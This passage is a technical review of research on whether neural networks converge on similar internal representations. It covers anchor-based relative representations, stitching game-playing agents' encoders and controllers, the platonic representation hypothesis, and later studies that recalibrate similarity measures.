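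Swapping in an encoder of a different design lowered scores more on finer-grained tasks. A classifier trained on one vision transformer's representations scored 91.9 on a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and 84.3 when a smaller vision transformer encoded the images instead. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the same swap lowered the score from 78.9 to 48.3. With text encoders, the average score on a set of encyclopedia topics fell from 97 to 80, but the standard deviation was 21 points, so some pairs worked together much better than others.

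Moschella and colleagues also found that similarity between relative representations was related to a network's performance. They trained about 2,000 networks to classify scientific papers from their citation links, and compared each with one reference network that did the task well. A network's similarity to the reference rose with its accuracy during training. The average correlation was 0.955, excluding networks that never got past 50% accuracy.

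They acknowledge that they know little about how to choose anchors. Picking them at random, spreading them as far apart as possible, using cluster centres and using frequent words all gave comparable results. With a frozen encoder, accuracy rose steadily as they added anchors, but when the encoder was still learning, more anchors sometimes made training unstable or collapsed the representations. The worst swaps in the image tests involved classifiers trained on RexNet, the only encoder with more dimensions than there were anchors. They suspect the cause was having too few anchors.

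### Anchors are paired data

Moschella and colleagues call the swaps "zero-shot" because no layer is trained at the join, but the method does not match representations by structure alone. It requires knowing, for some vectors in one network, which vectors in the other stand for the same things. The word test used 300 known pairs, and the language test used hundreds of translated sentences. In *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, Moschella (2024) states that the approach exploits a "partial correspondence" between the two sources of data.

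The anchors have to be paired correctly. In the two-dimensional example, if someone lists the second network's anchors in the wrong order, the input's description there becomes (0.96, 0.6) instead of (0.6, 0.96). In the first network, that description matches a different input, in the direction (0.96, −0.28) on the other side of the horizontal axis, so the mistake can't be detected from the numbers alone. The anchor pairs now supply the information that the stitching layer got from labels, and if they were wrong (pictures of 7s paired with pictures of 8s, say), a classifier would tend to mistake one digit for the other.

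Maiorca nonetheless argues that swapping encoders without training the join is a harder test to pass by accident than trained stitching. He accepts Smith and colleagues' warning that two networks can fit together without being alike inside, but thinks the danger is greatest when training optimises the fit directly. His argument seems right, provided that the pairs are sound.

Maiorca also argues that the choice of pairs encodes a task. Pairing a picture of a cat with the word "cat" preserves the concept and ignores the medium. Pairing an ordinary picture of a house with a Van Gogh version of it holds the scene fixed and isolates the style. The same two spaces can therefore be matched in several ways, each correct for its purpose. This significantly complicates transferring goals. If a designer pairs scenes that differ only in colour, the match will treat colour as irrelevant, and a goal that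 concerned colour would lose its meaning when transferred.

Later methods need fewer pairs but still need some. Maiorca also describes a technique that uses a few known pairs to estimate more, and reports results comparable to those from a full set of anchors with about a tenth as many. *ReLATE* (2026) learns its anchor vectors instead of using real inputs, but it learns them from paired images and text. A different approach, vec2vec, matches two text models without any pairs and is covered in a later section.

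### Joining one agent's eyes to another's controller

The experiments that come closest to moving a goal use agents that learn to play games from pixels. In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) split such agents into an encoder and a controller. The controller chooses the actions and embodies what the agent has learned to pursue. Their main game was CarRacing, in which the agent drives a car seen from above and earns points for progress along a randomly generated track.

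They varied how the game looked (green, red or blue grass, or a more distant camera) and what the agent had to do. In the "slow" task, the agent lost 100 points if it went above a set speed, but no longer lost a little at every step. The other two tasks changed the controls, one by shuffling the order of the actions and the other by removing the option to do nothing. They wanted to combine an encoder from an agent trained on red grass with a controller from an agent trained on a different task on green grass, to get an agent that could do that task on red grass.

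The controllers had to learn from relative representations from the start, which caused a problem that the earlier work did not have. In reinforcement learning, the encoder keeps changing while the controller learns, which shifts the anchors' vectors and therefore the controller's coordinates. R3L smooths these shifts by replacing each anchor vector with a running average that keeps 99.9% of its previous value at every step. Maiorca calculates that the effect of an old value fades over about 1,000 updates.

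The fitted map behind the driving and landing scores in the first section came from a follow-up, Semantic Alignment for Policy Stitching (SAPS), in which Ricciardi and colleagues went back to ordinary agents. They fitted an affine map using only paired frames, not the game's score. The map's output is in the second agent's own coordinates, so that agent's controller needs no retraining. However, SAPS needs a separate map for every pair of encoders, whereas relative representations put any number of agents into one shared set of coordinates.

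The table gives average scores for an encoder trained on red grass and controllers trained on green grass. The intact agents, used for comparison, drove on green grass.

| Controller's task | Intact ordinary agent | Intact R3L agent | Halves joined directly | Halves joined with R3L | Halves joined with SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 829 | 832 | 157 | 810 | 859 |
| Slow | 996 | 624 | 83 | 476 | 824 |
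| Shuffled actions | 879 | 874 | 138 | 790 | 838 |
| No "do nothing" action | 889 | 862 | 252 | 817 | 853 |

On three of the four tasks, both methods produced drivers nearly as good as agents trained end to end. Training an agent on several colours did not achieve the same result. An agent trained on green, red and yellow grass scored 900 on red but 158 on blue, where agents trained on blue scored about 850. Joining halves also saves time. Four training runs (13 hours) supply the parts for all 16 combinations of look and task, which would take 52 hours to train separately.

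Results were worse on the slow task, which has a different reward. Even before any swap, R3L scored only 624, against 996 for an ordinary agent. After a swap it averaged between 268 and 564, depending on the encoder. For the red encoder the standard deviation was 430 around an average of 476, so some pairs of halves drove well and others hardly at all. SAPS averaged between 746 and 824, which Ricciardi and colleagues describe as comparable to intact agents, but that is at least 170 points below the ordinary agent's score.

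A changed viewpoint was harder than a changed colour. With the distant camera, R3L's joined agents scored 527–673 on every task except the slow one, compared with 820 for the intact R3L agent on the standard task. SAPS scored 626–738 on the same tasks.

Joined agents failed more badly in games where small errors do more damage. R3L's intact agents won Pong by 20 or 21 points out of a possible 21. Its joined agents averaged between −7 and 8, with standard deviations of 17 to 20 points, so some won easily and some lost badly. In Boxing, where 100 is a perfect result, intact agents scored 88 to 95 and joined ones 11 to 66. Breakout was difficult for R3L even without a swap. Its intact agents scored 146 on the plain background, compared with 298 for ordinary agents. Ricciardi and colleagues think a slightly wrong vector leads to a slightly wrong action, which can lose a point in Pong, while a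 car that drifts can correct its course a moment later.

Lunar landing shows the same pattern, in which the swap that placed the greatest demands on the controller failed. R3L could not train agents for that game. The earlier scores showed that agents joined with SAPS did far worse than intact ones, even when both halves had learned under the same gravity. When the controller came from an agent that had learned to land under weaker gravity, the map barely helped, with average scores of −242 and −204, compared with −276 and −271 for halves joined directly.

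### What the two agents had to share

Both methods needed paired frames, so the limits on recolouring and replaying described above apply to both. R3L also needed controllers trained on relative representations. SAPS needed no special training, but it relied on an affine map being enough, and Ricciardi and colleagues expect such a map to fail when tasks differ drastically in reward or in what the agent observes. In both cases the agents came from close variants of the same game, with the same or nearly the same physics, and had the same network design.

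Recent robotics work asks for similar things. *UniLatent* (2026) moves a policy from one robot to another by freezing the image encoder that the second robot will use and training the first robot's encoder to agree with it on paired renderings of the same scene. It minimises

‖E_S(o_S) − E_T(o_T)‖²

where o_S and o_T are the two renderings and E_S and E_T are the encoders of the source and target robots. The policy learns from demonstrations in the first robot's encoding and then runs on the second. It gives its commands as a position and orientation for the gripper plus an open-or-close signal, a set of actions that both robots share.

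These game experiments transferred a trained controller, and the game's score showed whether the transfer had worked. Ricciardi and colleagues could tell that a swap had failed in Pong because the agent lost. The score doesn't always show why a swap failed. In the slow driving task, for example, a low total could mean that the agent drives too fast or that it steers badly. Errors would be harder to detect if a reward function were transferred to a new model, because the translated reward would itself be used to judge the new model's behaviour. An agent could then score highly on a mistranslated goal, and nobody would notice without some other way of checking what the designer had meant.

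## The platonic representation hypothesis

Swapping one network's encoder for another's works only if both networks arrange the same inputs in similar ways. The anchor experiments show that many networks do, but they don't explain why. In a 2024 position paper, Huh and colleagues explain it by claiming that neural networks are converging on the same statistical model of reality in their internal spaces, even when they learn from different data, with different objectives, and in different modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text). The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the world they depict corresponds to the objects.

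The hypothesis goes further than the Anna Karenina scenario of Bansal and colleagues, in which successful networks end up alike. Huh and colleagues add that the shared representation reflects the world, specifically how likely events are to occur together. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) points out that models trained on the same data might be alike only because they picked up the same quirks of that data, so similarity between vision models and language models would be better evidence for the hypothesis.

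Huh and colleagues also suggest that convergence could let people map one domain onto another without paired data. The vec2vec work develops this idea into a stronger version of the hypothesis.

### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues describe each model by its kernel, here the table of dot products between its vectors. To compare a vision model with a language model, they compute the vision model's kernel from pictures and the language model's kernel from the pictures' captions, treating each picture and its caption as the same item.

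The mutual nearest-neighbour score measures how far two models agree on which items are close together. For each item i, list its k nearest neighbours in model A and in model B, count the items that appear on both lists, and divide by k. The score is the average over all n items:

score = (1/n) Σ |S_A(i) ∩ S_B(i)| / k

Here S_A(i) and S_B(i) are the two lists. Suppose there are five captioned pictures and k is 2:

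| Item | Nearest two, vision model | Nearest two, language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 1 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, car | 0.5 |
| Car | truck, dog | truck, cat | 0.5 |
| Truck | car, dog | car, cat | 0.5 |

The average is 0.7, but the score expected by chance is already 0.5, because each item has only four possible neighbours and two random lists of two would share one item on average. The chance level falls as the collection grows. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 with about 1,000 items, for which *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) calculates a chance level of about 0.01.

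Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend towards similarity, even between models of the same modality. They argue that CKA is too strict because it counts the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. When they varied a related score from global to local, the trend became clearer as the neighbourhoods shrank. The evidence for the hypothesis is therefore mostly about which items are close neighbours, and much less about the layout of the whole space. A planner like LeWorldModel's also relies on the long distances.

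The score also takes the correct pairing as given. A high score means that this pairing preserves neighbourhoods, but not that anyone could find it without being told the pairs. On the evenly spaced colour wheel, for example, shifting every hue by one step would score as well as the true pairing.

### The evidence from 2024

In the first of two main comparisons, Huh and colleagues measured how similarly 78 vision models represented 1,000 photographs of scenes from Places-365. They also tested how well each model's representations supported 19 other classification tasks, and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. When they grouped the models by the number of tasks solved, the models that solved the most were the most similar to one another, while those that solved few varied more.

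Most of the 78 models were similar in architecture and training objective. Sixty were residual networks trained with contrastive objectives, which teach a network to tell related pairs of inputs from unrelated ones, and many of these differed mainly in their training images. Another 17 were vision transformers, which accounted for most of the variety in training objectives. The remaining model was an untrained network.

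The second comparison, across modalities, used 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia, five vision models and 11 language models of different sizes, according to Quanta Magazine. Huh and colleagues averaged each language model's vectors over the words of a caption, compared every layer of the language model with every layer of the vision model, and kept the highest score. They measured a language model's quality by how few bits it needs to encode each byte of ordinary web text. Agreement between a language model's neighbourhoods and those of the vision models rose roughly linearly with the language model's quality. Better vision models also agreed more with the language models.

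The 11 language models came from three families, so they are not 11 independent tests of the trend. Vision encoders from CLIP scored higher than the others, and their scores fell after further training to classify ImageNet photographs. These results are a useful check on the score but not evidence of convergence, because CLIP is trained to match pictures with text.

The highest score, about 0.16 out of 1, was about 16 times the chance level, but it meant that the two models shared on average only 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences that still need explaining. For comparison, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean*, measured about 0.5 between models of the same modality. Scaling up has not closed the gap on the original test. Balestriero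 and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, found a score of 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger and newer language model, and 0.184 for a small text model that they had trained on different descriptions of the same images.

Huh and colleagues also found that language models agreeing more with the vision model DINOv2 did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and the relationship was again roughly linear. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, performance stayed low and then rose abruptly among the models with the highest agreement. These are correlations among models that differ in many ways, and a bigger model trained on more text would probably do better on both tests whatever its internal geometry. Koepke and colleagues later found that the trend levels off for newer language models, while Herbst and colleagues found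 that it persists when the captions are clean and informative.

### Three proposed causes

Training picks a function with low average error from all those the network can compute, usually with some pressure towards simple solutions. Huh and colleagues link each part of this process to a possible cause of convergence.

The first proposed cause of convergence is the number of tasks a network must perform. Fewer representations work for a hundred tasks than for ten. More data has the same effect, since every example is another constraint. Predicting the next word of arbitrary text amounts to performing many tasks, which would help explain why the representations of general-purpose models have become more alike.

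The second cause is capacity. If there is a best representation for a given objective, small networks may be unable to reach it and settle on different approximations. Larger networks can get closer to the best one, which also brings them closer to one another.

The third is a bias towards simplicity. A very large network could fit its data in many needlessly complicated ways, but Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks favour simple fits even without an explicit penalty for complexity, and that this bias is stronger in larger networks.

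These arguments better explain why networks should come to contain the same information than why that information should have the same shape. Suppose a final linear layer computes the answer to every task from a representation. If one direction of the representation is stretched to three times its length, the final layer can divide by three, and every task works as before. But the stretch changes the kernel and may change which points are nearest neighbours. Adding tasks of this kind can't determine which version a network learns, so something else in training must. The 2024 experiments also can't separate the three causes, since better models tend to be larger and to have seen more data.

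### Similarity as co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also propose what the shared kernel might be. Their candidate is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Suppose red, orange and blue each make up 10% of the colours in a set of scenes. If colours were unrelated, red and orange would make up 1% of pairs of nearby colours. If they actually make up 4%, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. If red and blue make up only 0.5% of pairs, their PMI is log 0.5, or about −0.69.

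The derivation starts with an idealised world, a sequence of discrete events. A modality such as vision turns each event into a different observation. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations. Positive pairs come from nearby moments and negative pairs from unrelated moments. The learner must classify each pair as positive or negative using only the dot product of its vectors for the two observations.

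If a fraction p of the pairs are positive, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a particular pair is positive:

odds = [p / (1 − p)] × P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))

For red and orange, with as many positive pairs as negative ones, the odds are 4 to 1. The best possible learner would therefore say there is an 80% chance that the pair is positive. The logarithm of the odds is the PMI plus a constant that depends only on p. Since the learner reads its answer from the dot product, the best it can do is to make the dot product equal to that value:

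f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

In another common version of the task, the learner picks the true partner from several candidates. This task alone would allow the offset c to depend on a, but the dot product and the PMI both stay the same when a and b swap places, so c must be the same for every observation.

The last step brings in the second modality. Because each observation corresponds to exactly one event, two pictures occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do the two matching captions. The vision learner and the language learner therefore have the same PMI table, and their kernels differ at most by a constant. The constant disappears when one works out distances:

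‖f(a) − f(b)‖² = PMI(a, a) + PMI(b, b) − 2 PMI(a, b)

In this idealised world, the distance between any two events would be exactly the same in separately trained vision and language models, and each event would occur equally often in both. Structure-only matching needs precisely these conditions. A symmetry in the world's own statistics could still defeat it, since both models would inherit that symmetry. The PMI table also leaves out the order of events, so a process and the same process run backwards give the same table. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a reason to take the problem of symmetry seriously. It traces curved arrangements in word embeddings to words whose co-occurrence depends only on how far apart they lie along some continuous variable. Shifting all these words along that variable together would leave those statistics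 unchanged. The paper also supports the first half of the derivation, since it builds on a result that simple word-embedding models learn the main components of a table very close to PMI.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on real data by comparing three layouts of colours. The first was a standard colour space designed to match human perception, the second came from how often colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and the third came from language models' vectors for 20 colour words. All three layouts were roughly the same. But Huh and colleagues had used their knowledge of which colour was which to rotate, flip and rescale the layouts into the best fit. The result therefore shows that the shapes are similar, but not whether a program could have matched the colours without that information.

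### Where the derivation falls short

A network's kernel can equal the PMI table only if some set of vectors has the table's entries as its dot products, and not every table has such a set. Huh and colleagues prove that one exists if each event recurs near itself far more often than by chance and the PMI values for different events fall in a narrow range no higher than zero. Red and orange in the example above violate the second condition because they occur together more often than by chance. Huh and colleagues call this condition somewhat strict, but argue that it can probably be relaxed because models could converge without representing the table exactly.

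The derivation also covers contrastive learners, but the language models in the 2024 comparison learned to predict the next word. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate account of these models, using artificial languages that share their upper grammatical rules, which stand for meaning, but have different lower rules and vocabularies. The best possible predictor must work out the shared upper levels from the words and then work back down to the next word, so two languages have the middle steps of its calculation in common. Transformers trained on these languages likewise represented translated sentences most similarly in their middle layers, even when each transformer had learned only one of the languages. A single model trained on two languages represented them in the same coordinates only when its training data contained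 enough sentences that mixed them. These mixed sentences partly substitute for paired data, because they put a phrase from one language where its equivalent in the other would have gone.

The most important assumption is that each observation determines the event behind it. The word "apple" doesn't meet this assumption, because the apple could be red or green, while a photograph would show its color. Huh and colleagues accept that words may fail to convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech". In their more cautious version of the hypothesis, how closely two models' representations can match is limited by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity.

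A small experiment by Huh and colleagues fits this version. They had a language model summarise very detailed picture captions to various lengths, and the longer the summary, the better the language models' neighbourhoods agreed with the vision models'. The computer vision researcher Alexei Efros, who advised three of the four people behind the hypothesis, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions carried very similar information by design, which most data don't. A goal may well depend on information that the two sources don't share. If a designer wants a robot to collect only the red apples, and the other model has learned from text that rarely mentions the apples' colour, the structure common to the two models may not contain the goal.

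Huh and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Robotics has no standard way to represent the state of the world, and they have not seen the same convergence there. A system built for one narrow purpose may do best with shortcuts that have little to do with reality. Some of the similarity may also arise because the people who build AI systems often want them to resemble human reasoning and choose designs that suit the available hardware.

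Researchers also do not agree on what the networks are converging towards. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that it is a table of which objects have which attributes. On their account, a representation is roughly a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the object, and every model learns the same attributes but may weight them differently. Objects that share many attributes would then be neighbours in every good model, while longer distances could differ between models. This would explain why nearest-neighbour scores show a trend that is mostly absent from CKA scores. The account also predicts that models agree more about things that are common in training data, and Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models do agree more about frequent words. If a goal consists of a distance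 to a target, models with different weights would rank the same states differently.

### A proof for deep linear networks

The three causes and the PMI derivation leave open which of many equally accurate networks training will produce. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) answers this for a simplified kind of network, explaining in detail a proof from *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025). Balestriero and LeCun, whose proof for a different kind of network is covered in a later section, call it the closest earlier proof they know of.

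The network multiplies its input by a series of matrices, with no other operations between them:

f(x) = M_out W_D … W_1 M_in x

Training adjusts the matrices W, while M_in and M_out stay fixed and stand for the rest of a larger network. The correct output is a linear function of x plus random noise. Two networks, A and B, may differ in depth, width, starting weights and fixed matrices. A receives x multiplied by one invertible matrix, and B receives x multiplied by another. According to the theorem, under a certain model of training, every hidden layer of A matches every hidden layer of B, up to a rotation or reflection and a change of overall scale.

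This is surprising because two networks that both reach the lowest possible error will usually have different internal representations. If one layer multiplies by an invertible matrix T⁻¹ and the next multiplies by T, the two cancel, so the network's output and error stay the same. But the representation between the layers changes, and for most of the infinitely many choices of T, so does its kernel.

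What selects among these solutions is the way training works in practice. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the weights in steps of finite size, each based on a small random sample of the data. To a first approximation, this is equivalent to minimising the error plus a small penalty on the size of the gradients, the slopes that determine each step:

average error + η × average ‖gradient‖²

Here η is the step size. Noise in the labels keeps the individual gradients from vanishing even at the lowest error, so the penalty still differs between solutions. Making a layer's output larger increases the gradients for the layer after it and reduces them for the layer before it, and the penalty is lowest where the two effects balance.

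A small example shows how this balance removes the difference between two views. Suppose a network with two trained layers must output two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1, and the labels contain equal noise on both. Network A receives (x₁, x₂), while network B receives (4x₁, x₂). The hidden layer holds (a₁x₁, a₂x₂), and the second layer divides by a₁ and a₂, so any non-zero values give the same output. Working out the penalty gives a quantity proportional to

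s (1/a₁² + 1/a₂²) + 2 (a₁² + a₂²)

where s is the total variance of the input, which is 2 for A and 17 for B. The penalty is lowest when a₁ and a₂ have the same size, 1 in network A and about 1.71 in network B. B's hidden layer is therefore an enlarged copy of A's, and all the angles and relative distances agree, although B's input was stretched.

Weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, leads to a different result. If it acted alone, A would settle on (1, 1) and B on (2, 1), so B's representation would still partly reflect its stretched input. Ziyin and Chuang show that weight decay prevents the match in general, and they list other conditions that do so. With infinitely small training steps there is no gradient penalty, and the result depends on the starting weights. Networks also differ if one stops at a solution that isn't the best, if each sees features the other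 lacks, or if instability prevents training from reaching the matching solution.

Transforming the labels also breaks the match, although transforming the inputs does not. Ziyin and Chuang say that nobody has yet confirmed this prediction by experiment. It would matter for transferring goals, because a goal is more like a label than an input in that it determines what counts as the right output. The internal representations of two models of the same world that had learned to pursue different goals might then not match, even in the idealised case.

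The proof doesn't rely on any of the three causes that Huh and colleagues proposed. The networks have only one task, and the competing solutions all compute the same function, so they have the same capacity and are equally simple. Ziyin and Chuang conclude that similarity can come from the training process alone. Their proof identifies the solutions that minimise the error plus the gradient penalty, but it doesn't show that training reaches them. It also requires the remaining errors to be independent of the input, which isn't the case when the correct function is too complicated for the network to compute.

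Ziyin and colleagues tested the prediction on pairs of six-layer networks trained on handwritten digits, after scrambling the digits differently for each network. Every layer of one network matched every layer of the other almost perfectly, both for linear networks and for networks with a simple non-linear operation between layers. Two vision transformers of different sizes, both trained on ImageNet, also had clearly similar layers, especially the later ones, but the match was far from perfect. In the linear networks, all the layers match partly because the middle layers only rotate what they receive. The proof assumes, as the PMI derivation does, that each view of the data can be converted into the other without loss, which is true of scrambled digits but not of a photograph and its caption.

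## How much convergence survives better measurement

Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures and, for each pair of models, reported the best score among all pairs of layers. Much of the dispute over their hypothesis concerns choices like these, and in January 2026 Quanta Magazine named the selection of inputs as one of the main points of contention. Phillip Isola, the senior member of the 2024 team, told the magazine that half the field thought the claim obvious and the other half obviously wrong. Three groups have since rerun the measurements with stricter methods. Their results affect how well models could be matched without examples, because a program that pairs states by shape can use only the structure that two models actually share.

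### Similarity by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wide and deep models can score as similar even when they have nothing in common.

A model's width is the number of entries in its vectors. CKA compares two models' kernels, and kernels behave oddly when the vectors have many more entries than there are inputs to compare. Almost any two inputs then end up nearly at right angles. This happens in every model, so the kernels look alike whatever the networks have learned. For n inputs and two unrelated sets of random vectors with d entries each, Gröger and colleagues' formula for the chance signal leads to

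chance CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, unrelated vectors would have a CKA of about 0.2 if they had 256 entries, 0.5 if they had 1,024, and 0.8 if they had 4,096. Real representations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still rises with width. Larger language models usually have wider vectors, so a rise in CKA could come from width alone.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score doesn't have this problem. If two models are unrelated, each of an item's k neighbours in one model has a k in n − 1 chance of being among its k neighbours in the other, so the chance score is k/(n − 1) at any width. With Huh and colleagues' settings, this is the 0.01 or so noted earlier.

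Depth raises both kinds of score because deeper models give more pairs of layers to search. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 24 give 288 pairs, and a language model with 80 layers gives 960. The best of 960 chance results will usually be higher than the best of 288. In simulations with random layers, Gröger and colleagues found that the best CKA score kept rising as they added layers.

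Their correction works by shuffling. They keep one model's vectors in order and shuffle the other's, so that each picture goes with the wrong caption, and recompute the score. After several hundred shuffles, they take as a threshold τ the score that only about 5% of the results exceed. Since the highest possible score is 1, the calibrated score is

calibrated = (observed − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

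Suppose a narrow pair of models scores 0.40 where the threshold is 0.20, and a wide pair scores 0.85 where the threshold is 0.80. Both have a calibrated score of 0.25, although the wide pair's raw score is about twice as high. To correct for depth, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer and repeat the whole search for the best pair of layers, so that the threshold accounts for high scores found by chance when searching many pairs.

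They applied this to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions as the original study. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models. The Procrustes row, based on how well the best rotation fits one space onto the other, comes from 48 of the pairs.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
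|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes fit | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in overall geometry largely disappears, although 0.45 is not zero. The similarity itself remains, as all 204 pairs scored significantly better than shuffled pairs on both global and local measures. Larger models no longer become steadily more alike in their overall layout, but their local neighborhoods still do. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

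They add that the agreement doesn't extend to how close the neighbours are. They tested this with a version of CKA in which similarity falls off very quickly with distance, so that only close pairs count. At the narrowest setting, calibrated scores fell to about zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because that setting leaves very little to compare. Koepke and colleagues found that a picture in this collection and its nearest neighbour have an average cosine similarity of 0.80 in the vision model DINOv2. For vectors of length 1, the narrowest setting turns that into a similarity of about two billionths, so both kernels contain ones for each item compared with itself and almost nothing else. At the next setting, where a nearest neighbour would have a similarity of about 0.45, agreement reappeared.

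### From a thousand items to fifteen million

An item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 may be only loosely similar to it. In a small collection, a photograph of a car and its caption may both be nearest to the only other vehicle. With a million items, the vision model may match the photograph to a car in the same pose, while the language model matches the caption to one about the same make of car. The two models' nearest neighbours then differ, even though both matches are reasonable.

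Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items as queries and enlarged the pool of candidate neighbours, first to a million Wikipedia items and then to 15 million from the web. Between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, meaning that the average number of shared neighbours out of ten fell from 1.35 to 0.08. The score for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The lower scores are still far above chance, which is below one in a million for a pool of that size. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

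A score can fall in a larger pool just because the task is harder, so the same test was also run on pairs of models from one modality. Scores for one pair of language models and two pairs of vision models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. They at most halved as the pool grew, while the score between images and text fell about fiftyfold over the same range. Choosing the layers again at each pool size did not change the pattern, nor did using other encoders, including CLIP. Rewriting the captions as 500-word descriptions raised the scores, but they still fell as the pool grew.

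When the neighbourhood grew with the pool, to 10,000 neighbours out of a million, the score stayed about the same as before. Both that neighbourhood and the original ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the pool, so the original test had measured membership of a broad region. Koepke and colleagues say that the local agreement Gröger and colleagues found and the global agreement that disappeared in their analysis are "different views of the same coarse overlap". Better language models also agreed more with DINOv2 in the small pool. In the pool of a million, this trend disappeared with ten neighbours and returned with 10,000.

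The convergence trend also weakens for newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and extended the 2024 trend line to those stronger than the original set. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted each new model's agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than the new models' average agreement did. The trend partly continued on HellaSwag, the common-sense test from the original study.

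They also dropped the assumption that each picture has exactly one caption. One data set had 11 generated captions per photograph, and another had 12 generated images per text prompt. The score fell as they added more of these items, even with neighbourhoods of 1%. They treat this as a fault in the score, because if a picture's nearest neighbour is another picture made from the same prompt, the language model has no separate item to match it. A modified score that merges such items and uses a fixed radius around each query stayed level. For matching, this means that a correct one-to-one correspondence between pictures and sentences may not exist.

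To see what the modalities do share, Koepke and colleagues used 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs with 500-word descriptions. They measured how similarly two models ranked the distances between all pairs of items. The rank correlation was about 0.95 for two vision models from the same family and about 0.82 for two from different families. A vision model and a language model reached only 51–58% of the level for vision models, but 83–92% of that level on CKA, which depends mostly on a few broad directions. The rank correlation between image and text models was 0.75 with only the three main directions in each space and fell to 0.55 with all of them.

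They conclude that image and text models agree on broad categories but organise the detail differently. Longer captions helped only up to 100–250 words, so missing information in the captions can't be the whole explanation. Within single classes, however, the rank correlation reached 77–85% of the level for vision models, compared with 51–58% for the whole collection, so disagreement over fine detail inside each class can't account for all of the gap.

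### Links and lengths

Gröger and colleagues' local and global measures differ in two ways at once. The neighbour score compares which items are linked over short ranges, while CKA compares how similar items are over all ranges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) covers the missing combinations.

To compare links on a global scale, they used each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that joins all the points. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. Two unrelated trees of this size would share about two links. To bring in distances, they gave each shared link a weight:

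w = exp( −|log d_A − log d_B| / τ )

Here d_A and d_B are the link's lengths in the two models, after a correction for overall scale, and τ now sets how strict the comparison is. When τ is 1, the weight is the shorter length divided by the longer one. When τ is 0.01, a 1% difference in length reduces the weight to about 0.37.

They used the same 204 pairs of models and the same shuffling correction as Gröger and colleagues. Agreement on links was better than chance for every pair, both for neighbours and for trees, and it generally rose with model size. Requiring the lengths to match as well reduced the scores at both scales:

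| Strictness | Neighbours: share of score kept | Tree: share of score kept |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The advantage of larger models also faded as the test became stricter, which is more informative than the drop in scores, since a stricter test must give lower scores. You et al. conclude that models converge on structure (which items are linked) at both scales, and much less on geometry (how long the links are). They agree with Gröger et al. that distances don't follow the trend, but dispute that convergence is limited to local neighbourhoods.

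The top row of the table can also be read more favourably. A weight of about 0.86 means that, on a typical link that both models have, the shorter length is roughly 86% of the longer one, so the models agree fairly well on those distances. But only a small minority of links are shared.

The evidence for global structure is weaker than it seems. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. For the image and text model pairs they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1, which would explain why You and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.968 between their two measures. The number of remaining shared links was above chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish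 that it grew with model size. You and colleagues also used only the original 1,024 items, so they haven't answered Koepke and colleagues.

### Replies in defence of convergence

Shi and colleagues argue that the retests conflict because some use stricter tests than others. The strictest test requires all distances to be equal. Weaker ones require only that the distances have the same order, or that the neighbours match, so two models can pass a weak test and fail a strict one. Huh and colleagues' idealised learners would pass the strictest test, but the evidence in their paper came from comparing neighbours, which is one of the weaker tests.

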